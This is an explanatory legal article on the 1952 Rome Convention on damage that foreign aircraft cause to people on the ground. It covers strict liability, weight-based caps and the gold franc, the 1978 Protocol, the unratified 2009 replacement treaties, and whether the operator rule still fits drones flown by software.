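# The 1952 Rome Convention on aircraft damage as a model for AI liability to bystanders

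## How does the 1952 Rome Convention compensate people on the ground?

The 1952 Rome Convention, formally the Convention on Damage Caused by Foreign Aircraft to Third Parties on the Surface, covers harm that aircraft from one country do to people and property on the ground in another. The aircraft's operator must pay for the harm whether or not anyone was careless, up to a limit based on the aircraft's weight. The "third parties" are bystanders, people whom an activity harms although they are neither its users nor its customers. The treaty came into force on 4 February 1958, according to the University of Oslo's copy of the text, *Convention on Damage Caused by Foreign Aircraft to Third Parties* (1952).

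Suppose a piece of a foreign cargo aircraft falls on someone in her kitchen. She has no contract with the airline, and she may never learn which of several companies let the part come loose. Ordinarily, she would have to prove negligence, meaning that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. Under strict liability, she only has to show that the aircraft caused her injury.

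*Liability of the operators and owners of aircraft for damage inflicted* (Mauritz, 2003) begins with the Bijlmer disaster. On 4 October 1992, an El Al Boeing 747 freighter lost both engines on its right wing minutes after leaving Schiphol airport and crashed into two blocks of flats in Amsterdam, killing the four people on board and about 44 on the ground. Dutch investigators blamed the design and certification of the structure that held the engines to the wing, together with a failure of the inspection system. They cleared the crew and ruled out the weather as a cause. The last ultrasonic inspection had missed a fatigue crack in one of the pins. Boeing's specialists thought that inspectors could have found it, but El Al disputed that.

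In the Netherlands, the general law of civil wrongs governs such damage, according to the encyclopedia entry *Air Transportation (Third-Party Liability)* (Max-EuP 2012). When a family has to prove negligence after a crash like this one, the manufacturer and the airline each have reason to blame the other. The family's best evidence will be an accident report, but investigators do not write these reports to assign blame, and Mauritz points out that they can take years to publish them in complex cases.

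### Why bystanders got the stricter rule

The choice of strict liability goes back to the Rome Convention of 1933, which the 1952 treaty replaced between states that had ratified both. The rapporteur of the expert committee behind the 1933 text gave four reasons for it. First, people on the ground are in a weaker position than the aircraft above them. Second, in most cases a victim cannot prove that the operator was negligent. Third, whoever uses a thing that brings new risks and special dangers owes other people certain guarantees. Fourth, strict liability is owed in return for the freedom to fly over private land, since landowners generally cannot legally stop aircraft from doing so.

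The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, took up the revision in 1947. Its sub-committee kept the rule despite the suggestion that air transport had become too ordinary to need one so severe. Fourteen states backed the rule in a survey. The United States and Canada were among the few that opposed it, and the United States wanted to let an operator escape liability by proving that it had taken the highest degree of care.

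*Crosby v. Cox Aircraft Company*, a later case from Seattle, contains a fuller argument against strict liability. In December 1984 a small aircraft ran out of fuel and crash-landed on Douglas Crosby's garage, doing $3,199.89 of damage. The owner and the pilot blamed a defective fuel valve made by another company. The trial court held them strictly liable, but the Supreme Court of Washington State reversed in 1987. Justice Callow, writing for the majority, reasoned that flying was no longer abnormally dangerous, because it was safer than driving and because regulation and due care could sufficiently reduce the risk to people below. He added that crashes have many possible causes, such as birds, metal fatigue and bad ground control, so the party at fault should pay. Injured passengers had to prove negligence, and he saw no reason to treat people on the ground better. The dissenting judge thought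 the majority had treated a policy question as one of classification, when what mattered was that the plane had come down on "a wholly innocent person".

Mauritz, on the dissenter's side, has the better argument. A low accident rate does not help the person hit by a rare crash, who finds it as hard to prove fault as victims did in the 1920s. Callow pointed victims to *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that lets a court infer negligence from the accident itself, but it does not fit every crash and an operator can rebut the inference. The comparison with passengers is also weaker now. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, airlines may not exclude or limit their liability for the first 100,000 Special Drawing Rights (SDR, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account) of a passenger's claim for death or bodily injury. It would be odd for someone who bought a ticket to fare better than someone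 who was at home. Airlines can also insure against ground damage far more easily than the people below can. None of these points depends on flying being especially dangerous, so the case for strict liability still holds now that flying is safer.

The convention's preamble sets out an exchange in which victims get adequate compensation and operators get a reasonable limit on what they owe, "in order not to hinder the development of international civil air transport". Tractatenblad's *Verdrag betreffende schade aan derden op het aardoppervlak toegebracht door buitenlandse luchtvaartuigen* (1953), part of the Dutch government's treaty series, reproduces the full English text.

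### What the victim proves, and who pays

Under Article 1, the victim only has to prove that an aircraft in flight, or a person or thing falling from it, caused the damage. The damage must be a direct consequence of the incident. Lawyers disagree on what to call this kind of liability. Mauritz prefers "absolute", because an operator may have to pay for damage that somebody else caused and can use only the defences listed in the treaty. ICAO's *Study of Legal Issues Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2015) uses the more common word "strict". The choice of label does not affect the result.

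The claim goes against the operator. Article 2 defines this as the person who was making use of the aircraft at the time, including through employees who were on the job but exceeding their authority. There is one qualification. If the party that granted the use of the aircraft kept control of its navigation, that party is the operator. Control of navigation is a question of fact, and ICAO lists the kind of thing a court would look at: who set the course, who gave the crew orders about navigation, who decided on stops for fuel and maintenance. (Whether any of this still works when no pilot is on board is a separate problem.)

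With modern aircraft financing, the owner and the operator are often different companies, and a bystander has no way to know what they have arranged. The Convention therefore presumes that the registered owner is the operator, unless the owner proves in the lawsuit that someone else was and, where procedure allows, takes steps to bring that party into the case. This lets the victim sue whoever is listed in the aircraft register. Under Article 3, if the operator had the exclusive right to use the aircraft for fourteen days or less, the party that supplied it is also liable, and the victim may collect the whole sum from either.

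If someone takes an aircraft without permission, Article 4 makes the taker liable. The person who had the right to control the aircraft's navigation is also liable, unless he proves that he took due care to prevent the unauthorised use. This reintroduces carelessness as a condition of liability, but requires the defendant to disprove it.

The Convention allows few defences. Under Article 5, nobody is liable for damage that results directly from armed conflict or civil disturbance, or after a public authority has taken the aircraft from the operator. Under Article 6, the operator pays nothing if the victim's own negligence was the sole cause, and proportionately less if it was a partial cause. Lightning, a flock of birds, or a hidden crack in a pin is not a defence. If the Convention had governed the Bijlmer crash, the argument between Boeing and El Al about the inspection would not have affected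 the families' claims against the airline.

Article 9 makes the Convention the exclusive remedy for surface damage against the operator, the owner, the others whom Articles 3 and 4 make liable, and the employees of all of them. They owe nothing beyond what the Convention provides, unless they meant to cause the damage. The victim gets an easy claim but gives up the right to bring a different one against the same people, such as an uncapped negligence suit under national law. Article 9 does not cover manufacturers, so a victim who can prove a defect may still sue the maker of the aircraft under whatever product liability law applies, and the Convention's cap does not limit that suit. Article 10 leaves it to national law whether an operator that has paid has recourse, meaning a right to recover the money from someone else, such as the manufacturer.

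### The cap and the gold franc

Article 11 caps what all liable parties together must pay for one aircraft and one incident. The cap depends on the maximum take-off weight in the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness. The dollar figures below use the conversion in ICAO's 2015 study.

| Maximum take-off weight | Cap in francs | In dollars, after ICAO |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg or less | 500,000 | 40,000 |
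| Over 1,000 to 6,000 kg | 500,000 + 400 for each kg over 1,000 | 40,000 to 200,000 |
| Over 6,000 to 20,000 kg | 2,500,000 + 250 for each kg over 6,000 | 200,000 to 480,000 |
| Over 20,000 to 50,000 kg | 6,000,000 + 150 for each kg over 20,000 | 480,000 to 840,000 |
| Over 50,000 kg | 10,500,000 + 100 for each kg over 50,000 | 840,000 and up |

The Convention also limits compensation to 500,000 francs for each person killed or injured. The total limit for aircraft in the lowest weight band is the same amount, so it covers one full claim for a death.

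The cap for an airliner of 70,000 kg is 10,500,000 + 100 × 20,000 = 12,500,000 francs. If the airliner kills 100 people on the ground and each claim is worth the personal maximum, the claims total 50,000,000 francs, four times the cap. Article 14 then reduces every claim in proportion, so each family receives a quarter of the maximum, 125,000 francs, or about $10,000 at ICAO's rate.

Property claims reduce each family's payment further. If the same crash also destroys buildings worth 25,000,000 francs, half of the cap, 6,250,000 francs, goes first to the death claims, which gives each family 62,500. The other half is shared between the property claims and the unpaid part of the death claims. These total 68,750,000 francs, so one eleventh of each is paid. Each family receives about 102,000 francs in all, or roughly $8,200, and the owners of the buildings recover about nine per cent of their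 loss.

Weight is also only a rough guide to how much damage an aircraft can do. In April 2002 a Rockwell Commander of about 1,300 kg flew into the Pirelli skyscraper in Milan. Max-EuP 2012 puts the toll at three dead, more than 150 injured and over €50 million of damage. The 1952 scale caps liability for an aircraft of that weight at 620,000 francs, which is about $50,000 at ICAO's rate and roughly a thousandth of the loss.

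All these dollar figures depend on the gold price chosen for the conversion. The Convention's franc is a unit of gold, not a national currency. Each franc is 65.5 milligrams of 90% pure gold, or 58.95 milligrams of fine gold. The personal maximum of 500,000 francs is 29.5 kilograms of fine gold, or about 948 troy ounces. The ICAO study's figure of $40,000 for this maximum implies a gold price of about $42 an ounce. That is the last official price the United States set, in 1973, and the market price has been many times higher for decades. At $1,000 an ounce, each family in the first version of the example would receive about $237,000 instead of $10,000, and at $4,000 an ounce, nearly $950,000.

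Article 11 requires courts to convert the Convention's caps into national currencies "according to the gold value of such currencies at the date of the judgment". In 1952 courts could look up an official gold value, but there has been none since governments stopped fixing their currencies to gold in the 1970s. The reference to the date of the judgment fits the market price of gold better than a lapsed official price, though no well-known judgment settles which one applies under the Rome Convention. The Warsaw Convention, the older treaty on passengers and cargo, uses the same gold franc. In *Trans World Airlines v. Franklin Mint* (1984), the US Supreme Court accepted a Warsaw cargo limit that American regulators had worked out from the last official price. The same reasoning in a ground-damage case would lead to ICAO's figures, whereas using the market price would give much higher caps. A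 1978 protocol avoids this problem by stating its caps in SDR, but only for the states that joined it.

The cap on liability does not apply in two situations. Under Article 12, an operator's liability is unlimited if the victim proves that the operator, or an employee acting within his authority, intended to cause damage. Anyone who wrongfully takes an aircraft and uses it without consent also has unlimited liability. Max-EuP 2012 adds gross negligence to the exceptions, but the 1952 text requires intent. A pilot who deliberately crashes, acting outside his authority, loses his own protection, but the airline's liability remains capped.

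### Collecting the money

Victims can collect compensation only if the operator can pay, so Article 15 allows each state to require foreign operators to carry insurance up to the cap. Operators may instead provide a cash deposit, a bank guarantee or a guarantee from the state of registration. The state may also require a certificate on board as proof. Because states can choose whether to require any of this, a victim's security depends on where she lives. If the operator is insured, other articles limit the insurer's own defences to a short list, let the victim sue the insurer directly if the operator goes bankrupt, and require the insurance money to go to victims before the operator's other creditors.

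Article 20 gives jurisdiction to the courts of the state where the damage occurred, and a claimant can sue elsewhere only if the defendant agrees. The 1933 treaty had also allowed suits in the defendant's own country. The single forum is acceptable for claimants because a final judgment can be enforced in the party state where the operator has its residence or main business. If the operator's assets there and in the state of the judgment fall short, the judgment can be enforced in any other party state where it has assets. The enforcing courts may not reopen the merits, though they may refuse a judgment that offends their public policy. Having all the claims in one country also makes the cap on liability workable, because the claims have to be added up before they can be reduced to fit within it.

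Time limits matter more than usual because the operator's liability is capped. A victim who neither sues nor notifies the operator within six months can claim only from what remains after those who met the deadline have been paid in full, which may be nothing after a large disaster. The right to sue ordinarily expires after two years, and always after three.

### Where the Convention stops

The Convention covers only damage caused in one party state by an aircraft registered in another, so a bystander hit in her own country by a domestic aircraft has no claim under it. Max-EuP 2012 notes that it would not have covered the attacks of 11 September 2001 even if the United States had been a party, because American aircraft did the damage on American soil. The Convention also excludes damage by military, customs and police aircraft, and damage already covered by a contract or an employment compensation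 scheme between the victim and the operator.

The aircraft must also be "in flight". For an aeroplane, this means from the moment the pilot applies power for the actual take-off until the end of the landing run, which excludes taxiing. Unmack points out that if jet blast from a taxiing aircraft damages a vehicle on the apron, its owner may therefore have to prove negligence.

The limit that affects most people is the last part of Article 1, which rules out compensation for "the mere fact of passage" of an aircraft that is obeying the air traffic regulations. A January 1950 draft covered damage "through contact, fire or explosion". The Swiss delegate objected that the airstream of a low-flying aircraft could set off an avalanche, and the delegates widened the text. Their next draft excluded damage from noise and from the passage of aircraft in normal flight. The final version kept the exclusion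 for lawful passage but dropped the words about noise. Mauritz reads this change as leaving it unclear whether people could claim for noise from an aircraft that was breaking the regulations.

Residents under the flight paths of Brussels tested the provision in litigation that lasted nearly twenty years. Belgium had ratified the Convention and written its rules into national law. *The 1952 Rome Convention on Surface Damage and Its Application*, published in the journal *Air and Space Law*, reports that the Brussels Court of Appeal held that airlines are not liable for aircraft noise to the extent that the aircraft and their operations comply with the rules of the air. The holding follows closely from Article 1, but it covers only lawful flights, so it does not settle the question the drafters left open. It does show that the promise of payment without fault is narrow, because a person hurt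 by a falling engine has a claim however careful the airline was, but a person who loses years of sleep to noise has no claim if the airline kept to the rules.

In what appears to be a separate case, however, the same court ordered the Belgian state to compensate some of the airport's neighbours for noise from aircraft landing on one of the runways, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium must pay noise compensation to residents around Brussels Airport*. The order rested on a March 2017 judgment that the state had breached the European Convention on Human Rights by failing to provide a healthy environment between 2004 and 2011.

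## Why did few states join, and what became of the 2009 replacements?

The Convention needed five ratifications to come into force. Pakistan provided the fifth, after Canada, Egypt, Luxembourg and Spain, and the Convention took effect ninety days later, on 4 February 1958. It had 49 parties in 2015, and Uganda and Ghana, whose membership took effect in 2018, brought the number to 51. ICAO's *Promotion de la ratification des instruments internationaux de droit aérien* (2025) still lists 51 parties as of 15 May 2025, about a quarter of ICAO's 193 members. The 1999 Montreal Convention on passengers and cargo had 141 parties on the same date.

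A few of the 51 parties have large airlines or busy airports: Brazil, Italy, Russia, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Japan and Germany never signed, according to the list of parties to the *Convention on Damage Caused by Foreign Aircraft to Third Parties*. The United Kingdom, France, the Netherlands and India signed in the 1950s but never ratified. Three states joined and later left. Canada's withdrawal took effect on 29 December 1976, Australia's on 8 November 2000 and Nigeria's on 10 November 2002.

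### The reasons for staying out

In mid-2001 ICAO's Secretary General asked every member state why so few had accepted the Convention or the 1978 protocol that amended it. Aníbal Mutti of Argentina, ICAO's rapporteur for one of the replacement treaties, reports in *Draft Convention on Compensation for Damage Caused by Aircraft to Third Parties* (2008) that 55 states replied, and that almost all of them thought the caps too low to give victims reasonable compensation. Fewer than a third of the members replied, so the survey doesn't show what the rest thought. ICAO's 2015 study also lists low caps first, and adds that some objected to the near-absolute liability, the jurisdiction clauses and the rules on insurance.

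Because the convention requires victims to sue where the damage happened, a government that joins exposes its airlines' assets to judgments from courts in every other party state. Its residents also lose the chance to sue a foreign airline in the airline's own country, where damages may be higher.

Mutti notes that lawyers blamed insurance for the failure of the 1933 treaty, which led to a further protocol in Brussels in 1938. He thinks the 1952 convention's long insurance chapter did not solve the problem either. States got what they wanted without a treaty by requiring any airline that flew over their territory to carry insurance.

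### What national laws provide instead

The British rule dates from the Air Navigation Act 1920, before either Rome treaty, and is now section 76 of the Civil Aviation Act 1982. The owner of an aircraft must pay for material loss or damage that the aircraft, or anything falling from it, causes to people or property below. Liability has no cap, and victims do not have to prove negligence, although their own negligence can count against them. If the owner has hired the aircraft out for more than fourteen days without a crew, the hirer pays instead. The section also bars claims in trespass and nuisance over ordinary lawful flights, much as the Convention excludes lawful passage.

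If the person in her kitchen lives in Birmingham, she can recover her whole loss under section 76. If Britain had ratified the Convention, her claim against an airline from another party state would have been just as easy to prove, but capped. Britain would have gained capped liability for its own airlines abroad and easier enforcement of judgments. Easier enforcement matters little when an airline has insurance and keeps flying to the country where it owes the money.

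Australia's *Civil Aviation (Damage by Aircraft) Act 1958* approved ratification, gave the Convention effect in Australian law and also covered certain operators in cases outside the treaty. The *Damage by Aircraft Act 1999* replaced it and makes both the owner and the operator liable without proof of fault, with no cap on liability.

The 1999 Act also covers some injuries that an aircraft causes indirectly. A crop-spraying aircraft in New South Wales struck a power line and left a live conductor hanging low over a field. A worker named Cook, who had come to deal with the damage, suffered a severe electric shock. In *ACQ v Cook* (2009), the High Court of Australia upheld his claim because the Act covers injury from something that results from an aircraft's impact. Parliament amended the Act in 2012 so that a victim's own carelessness reduces the damages and a defendant can recover a share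 from others at fault, but it did not add a cap.

France, which signed the Convention but never ratified it, also has strict liability without a cap. Germany caps strict liability according to the aircraft's weight, but lets victims sue for the rest if they can prove negligence. Article 9 of the Convention would not allow such a suit. Mutti observes that the Convention influenced the domestic law of most ICAO members, although few states ratified it.

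Australia provides the best evidence on whether states objected to strict liability or to the caps, because it removed the cap and kept strict liability. Evidence from Britain and France also suggests that the objection was to the caps, but evidence from North America does not. The United States and Canada both opposed strict liability while ICAO was drafting the treaty, and most American states still require proof of negligence, as Washington does after *Crosby*. Canadian victims generally have to prove negligence too, so Canada gave up strict liability along with the caps when it left the Convention.

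### The 1978 Protocol

Governments tried to repair the caps in Montreal in September 1978. Their protocol replaced the gold franc with the SDR and the five weight bands with four:

- **2,000 kg or less:** 300,000 SDR.
- **Over 2,000 to 6,000 kg:** 300,000 SDR plus 175 for each kilogram over 2,000.
- **Over 6,000 to 30,000 kg:** 1,000,000 SDR plus 62.5 for each kilogram over 6,000.
- **Over 30,000 kg:** 2,500,000 SDR plus 65 for each kilogram over 30,000.

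For the 70,000 kg airliner, the cap is 2,500,000 + 65 × 40,000 = 5,100,000 SDR. At $1.35 to the SDR, that is about $6.9 million, compared with $1 million for the same aircraft under the 1952 scale at ICAO's conversion rate. The protocol also limits compensation for each person killed or injured to 125,000 SDR. If the crash kills 100 people on the ground and each claim reaches that limit, the claims total 12,500,000 SDR, but the cap reduces each family's share to 51,000 SDR, or about $69,000. Death and injury claims now come before property claims, so the owners of any destroyed buildings receive nothing.

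Whether the 1978 protocol raised the cap depends on the price of gold. The 1952 cap for this aircraft equals about 23,700 troy ounces of fine gold, which is worth more than the 1978 cap if gold costs more than roughly $290 an ounce. Gold has cost more than that ever since the protocol came into force, so a court that used the market price would award victims less under the protocol than under the 1952 convention.

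The 1978 protocol needed only five ratifications, but took until 25 July 2002 to get them. It had 12 parties in 2015 and still had 12 in May 2025. The parties listed in LegaCarta's *Protocol to Amend the Convention on Damage by Foreign Aircraft* (1978) include Azerbaijan, Kenya, Morocco and Suriname, and Brazil is the only one with a large aviation industry. Britain and France, whose own laws had no cap on liability, did not join despite the higher caps.

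### How 11 September 2001 split the revision

The next attempt began in 2000, before the attacks, when Sweden proposed that ICAO's Legal Committee modernise the Convention by raising the caps and dealing with environmental damage. That proposal led to the 2001 questionnaire. Mutti explains that before the attacks, the law on ground damage had dealt with accidents, and the drafters of 1952 had not imagined that people would use aircraft to cause harm on purpose.

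Within a week of the attacks, insurers gave airlines seven days' notice that they were cancelling cover for damage to third parties from war and terrorism. They then sold some of it back at a higher price, typically with a limit of $50 million. That was far below what many aircraft leases and national rules required, so governments provided guarantees to keep airlines flying. The US Congress limited the airlines' liability for the attacks to the insurance they had carried that day. In 2004 the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, told ICAO's Assembly that insurers also planned to exclude damage from dirty bombs, electromagnetic pulse devices and biochemical materials.

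An ICAO study group produced a single draft treaty between December 2002 and November 2003, and the Legal Committee took it up in March 2004. A second group, working for ICAO's Council, then split it into one treaty for ordinary accidents and another for terrorism. A diplomatic conference in Montreal adopted both on 2 May 2009.

### The General Risks Convention

The treaty on ordinary accidents, known as the General Risks Convention, keeps strict liability for the operator. It covers damage in a party state from an aircraft on an international flight, wherever the aircraft is registered, and a party can extend it to domestic flights. Unlike the 1952 treaty, it therefore protects a bystander hit by her own country's airline. An aircraft is in flight from the moment its doors close, so taxiing counts. Passengers on another aircraft in a mid-air collision count as third parties. A victim's carelessness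 no longer reduces the award, though reckless or intentional conduct still does.

The caps apply to each event, and there is no longer a separate limit for each victim:

| Maximum mass of the aircraft | Cap in SDR |
|---|---|
| 500 kg or less | 750,000 |
| Over 500 to 1,000 kg | 1,500,000 |
| Over 1,000 to 2,700 kg | 3,000,000 |
| Over 2,700 to 6,000 kg | 7,000,000 |
| Over 6,000 to 12,000 kg | 18,000,000 |
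| Over 12,000 to 25,000 kg | 80,000,000 |
| Over 25,000 to 50,000 kg | 150,000,000 |
| Over 50,000 to 200,000 kg | 300,000,000 |
| Over 200,000 to 500,000 kg | 500,000,000 |
| Over 500,000 kg | 700,000,000 |

The 70,000 kg airliner falls in the band capped at 300 million SDR, about $405 million, which is nearly 59 times its cap under the 1978 Protocol. The conference knew airlines could insure these amounts because European Union Regulation 785/2004 already required the same ten figures as minimum third-party insurance for aircraft flying into, out of or over the EU.

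These amounts cap an operator's liability only if it proves either that neither it nor its staff were negligent or otherwise at fault, or that the damage was solely someone else's fault. Otherwise, its liability is unlimited. If the airliner does 400 million SDR of damage, the operator owes the first 300 million no matter who was at fault, and the remaining 100 million unless it proves one of those two things. Victims never have to prove that the operator was negligent. Under this treaty, the argument between Boeing and El Al over the missed crack would have affected the Bijlmer families' claims against the airline only if the total damage had passed 500 million SDR, the cap for a 747 freighter.

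The strict first layer with presumed fault above it comes from the Montreal Convention of 1999. Critics of the draft objected that concepts made for passengers do not suit people on the ground. An airline knows how many seats it has sold but cannot know how many people are under the flight path. The 2008 draft followed the passenger treaty in setting the strict layer per victim, at a figure between 250,000 and 500,000 SDR, with no cap on the total for the event. At the higher figure, an operator without any fault could have owed 50 million SDR for 100 deaths and 1.5 billion for 3,000.

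Mutti defended the borrowed formula, pointing out that a 1950 meeting in Taormina had already proposed layered liability for ground damage, before the Legal Committee dropped the idea in Mexico the following year. He also thought that unlimited liability, with the burden of proof on the operator, answered most of the objections to the 1952 system. The final text was a compromise that kept the presumption of fault but replaced the amount per victim with a total based on aircraft weight. This was sensible, because bystanders need the reversed burden of proof at least as much as passengers do, and insurers need to know the most that a blameless airline could owe.

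Mutti also describes a clause meant to stop inflation from eroding the caps, as it had the earlier ones. Once prices have risen by more than 10 per cent since the last revision, ICAO notifies the parties of new caps, which take effect six months later unless a majority of the parties object.

### The Unlawful Interference Convention

The other treaty, the Unlawful Interference Convention, covers hijackings and similar attacks. The operator is again strictly liable, with the same caps by weight, but the caps apply without it having to prove that it was not at fault. An International Civil Aviation Compensation Fund would pay for damage above the cap, up to 3 billion SDR per event. Airlines would collect the fund's money through charges on passengers and cargo leaving party states on international commercial flights.

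If hijackers crash the 70,000 kg airliner into a city and do 4 billion SDR of damage, the operator pays 300 million and the fund pays 3 billion. The remaining 700 million stays unpaid unless the victims prove that the operator or its employees contributed to the attack intentionally or recklessly. Even then, the operator has defences based on how it selected its staff and ran its security. The fund would have covered only part of the damage from an attack like that of 11 September, when insured losses alone ran to tens of billions of dollars.

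Victims also give up more than they do under the other treaties. They can claim only from the operator, the fund, and the people who committed, organised or financed the attack. Families of those killed on 11 September sued Boeing and airport security companies as well as the airlines, and this treaty would rule out suits like those against Boeing and the security companies.

The strongest resistance during the drafting was to making airlines pay for terrorism at all. Terrorists usually attack an airline to hurt a country, and governments control most of the means of stopping them, including intelligence and the rules for airport security. At the 2004 Assembly, IATA raised the issue of states' responsibility for aviation security. Christopher Petras, a writer on air law, went further, proposing that states be liable instead of airlines.

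The drafters kept the operator as the party to sue but limited what it could lose. The preamble, in ICAO's text, refers both to equitable compensation for victims and to "the need to protect the aviation industry". If insurance becomes unavailable or unaffordable, as it did in September 2001, the fund may also cover the operator's own share for future attacks. Passengers and shippers finance the fund, so no government has to pay from its own budget. Petras's proposal to make states liable suits terrorism better, since it puts the cost on those best placed to prevent an attack. But governments would have to sign a treaty that makes them defendants, and victims would depend on the solvency of whichever state had failed. Passengers and shippers are a more reliable source of money, though they have no more control over security than the people on the ground.

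### Neither treaty is in force

Each of the 2009 treaties needs 35 ratifications or accessions to enter into force. In 2015 the General Risks Convention had seven and the Unlawful Interference Convention had four. The status list for the General Risks Convention, formally ICAO's *Convention on Compensation for Damage Caused by Aircraft to Third Parties* (2009), now has twelve states: Bahrain, Benin, Congo, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Eswatini, Gabon, Ghana, Kuwait, Montenegro and Mozambique. The Unlawful Interference Convention has ten. ICAO's *Chronological List of Ratifications and Other Depositary Activities* (2026) lists no action on either treaty, the Rome Convention or its protocol from January to 10 July 2026.

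The terrorism treaty also has a passenger threshold, meant to ensure that its fund has enough contributors. It cannot take effect until the participating states account for 750 million departing passengers a year. The declarations in ICAO's *Convention on Compensation for Damage to Third Parties* (2009) add up to about 13.4 million, less than 2 per cent of the requirement, with no figure given for Gabon. The treaty could reach the threshold only if several very large aviation markets joined.

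ICAO has focused on promoting other treaties. None of the six it prioritised in *Promotion of the Ratification of International Air Law Instruments* (2024) deals with damage on the ground. ICAO's *Current Information for States on Ratification Matters* (2026) lists the treaties that the organisation's resolutions urge states to join, and it omits the Rome Convention and both of its replacements.

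Low caps alone probably don't explain why states stayed out of the Rome system. The General Risks Convention has far higher caps, which don't protect a negligent operator, yet none of the states that have large airlines and complained about the old limits in 1952 or 1978 has ratified it. A likelier explanation is that these states had little to gain. A passenger's journey can involve several countries and several possible courts, so a common rule benefits both airlines and travellers. But the ground damage from a crash is usually confined to one country, whose courts can apply their own law to an airline that already carries insurance there.

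## Does the operator rule still work when software flies the aircraft?

In 2013 South Korea asked ICAO's Assembly for a study group on liability for remotely piloted aircraft. The delegates first wanted to know whether the existing treaties needed fixing, so ICAO's lawyers examined the Rome Convention and its 2009 replacements. In a study that went to the Legal Committee in late 2015, they concluded that the rules on who pays would still work with no pilot on board.

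### ICAO's reasoning

The Convention does not define "aircraft", so ICAO took the definition from Annex 7 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. Annex 7 covers every machine that the air can hold up, except hovercraft. It does not require a crew, and it counts both remotely piloted and fully autonomous machines as unmanned aircraft. The category is older than the Rome treaties, since a 1929 protocol already required special authorisation to fly a pilotless aircraft over another country.

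Article 2 of the Rome Convention makes the operator liable, meaning the person making use of the aircraft, who need not be the one flying it. Treaty rules about pilots have adapted less well. The Chicago Convention obliges states to recognise each other's pilot licences, but ICAO's lawyers concluded that someone steering from the ground is not a "pilot" under that treaty, so the duty does not extend to remote pilots' licences. The Rome Convention avoids this problem because liability under it does not depend on who counts as a pilot.

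If one company owns the aircraft and holds the operating certificate for the whole system, it is plainly the operator. The lawyers saw more difficulty when several companies share components, for example when one hires another's control station near the destination. The tests in Article 2 could then identify different companies as the operator. ICAO still called the regime "legally adequate" for remotely piloted aircraft, because the 1952 text makes the registered owner pay unless it proves that another company was the operator.

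The 2009 treaties do not presume that the owner is the operator, a presumption the group that prepared the first draft removed because so many airlines now lease their aircraft. The victim therefore has to find out which company was operating the aircraft. The group expected this to be easy, since companies keep records of every flight and a court can order them to disclose documents. ICAO's lawyers were more cautious about pilotless aircraft and thought the effect would become clear only with experience.

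Leasing is a poor reason for dropping the presumption, because the operator becomes harder for a victim to find as more companies come between the owner and the flight.

ICAO's *36th Session of the Legal Committee* reports that the committee was broadly satisfied with the study but kept the subject on its programme because of other questions, such as flights across borders and over the high seas. ICAO then surveyed its members. According to ICAO's *Report on Agenda Item 2*, from the committee's next session, the secretariat took the replies to mean that no international legal issue needed urgent attention.

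### A delivery drone under both texts

Suppose a leasing firm in Luxembourg owns a 20-kilogram drone and has entered it in the national aircraft register. A courier has leased it for a year to fly parcels into Belgium. A supplier's software plans the route and steers, and nobody gives commands from the ground. The drone descends incorrectly and hits a pedestrian in a Belgian town, which causes her $300,000 in losses. Both countries are parties to the 1952 Convention.

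Under that text, the pedestrian can sue the leasing firm, whose name is in the register. She has to prove that the drone was in flight and caused her injuries, but she does not need to know anything about the software. The leasing firm avoids liability if it proves that the courier was using the drone and takes steps to bring the courier into the case. The courier then owes her compensation up to the cap of 500,000 francs. At ICAO's conversion rate that is $40,000, less than a seventh of her loss.

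The software supplier is probably not the operator. Its program sets the course and may decide when the drone recharges, which resembles the evidence of navigational control that ICAO lists. But under Article 2, a party that keeps control of navigation becomes the operator only if it also granted the right to use the aircraft, and here the leasing firm granted that right. If the supplier owned the drones and rented them out with its own software flying them, the supplier, not the courier, would be the operator.

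The pedestrian might also sue the supplier under ordinary negligence or product liability law, where the Rome cap does not apply. However, Article 9 shields the operator's agents as well as its employees from claims outside the Convention. A company that only sold a program is unlikely to be the courier's agent, but one that runs each flight from its own servers on the courier's instructions might be. If it is, she could not bring the uncapped claim.

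Suppose the General Risks Convention were in force in Belgium. The pedestrian would have to identify the courier herself, but the logo on the drone might belong to the shop that sold the parcel. Suing the leasing firm would not help, because this treaty protects owners and lessors that are not operators. Once she found the courier, she would have to prove no more than under the 1952 text, and she would recover her whole loss. The cap for an aircraft this light is 750,000 SDR, or about $1 million.

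If her losses were $1.5 million, the courier would owe the remaining half million too, unless it proved that neither it nor its employees or agents were at fault, or that someone else was solely at fault. The supplier's negligence counts against the courier if the supplier is its agent, but the courier's liability stays capped if the supplier is independent and solely to blame. The air law scholar Paul Dempsey, whom ICAO quotes, doubts that an operator would often have the evidence for either defence after a catastrophic accident. Getting that evidence would be even harder for a courier with no access to the supplier's code.

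Both treaties leave the courier's recourse against the supplier to national law, so the courier would have to rely on its contract or prove negligence or a defect. The leasing firm has nothing to recover unless it has paid.

Most real deliveries would fall outside both texts. A drone usually flies within one country, which the 1952 Convention does not cover and the General Risks Convention covers only if the state opts in. For most small drones, European and British rules require registration of the operator rather than the aircraft. The 1952 text would then have no registered owner to hold liable, and it might not apply, since it covers only aircraft registered in another party state. An operator's registration number on the drone could help the pedestrian as much as the old presumption would, provided the number is still readable after the crash and she can find out whose it is.

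The definitions of flight also fit drones poorly. Under the 1952 definition, flight ends with the landing run, but a drone that descends vertically has none. Under the 2009 definition, flight ends when a door opens for unloading, but a delivery drone may open its door in mid-air. A court could interpret either definition sensibly, but the drafters did not have such machines in mind.

Software also makes it possible to steal an aircraft remotely. If a hacker took over the drone, the company entitled to control its navigation would share the liability under Article 4 unless it proved that it had taken due care to prevent the takeover. That proof could depend on security updates that only the supplier can write.

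### Kazakhstan's request for a new treaty

Kazakhstan's *Harmonization of Aviation Liability Laws in the Era of Autonomous Flight* (2025), a working paper for that year's ICAO Assembly, takes the opposite view. Kazakhstan argued that the existing conventions assume human control and might apply to AI-directed flights only by analogy. It wrote that the operator "may be a software provider, drone network manager, or automated system", and that an algorithm has no legal personality. It asked for a study group on autonomous aviation liability and work towards a new convention or protocol, which might define roles such as "autonomous operator" and "software manager".

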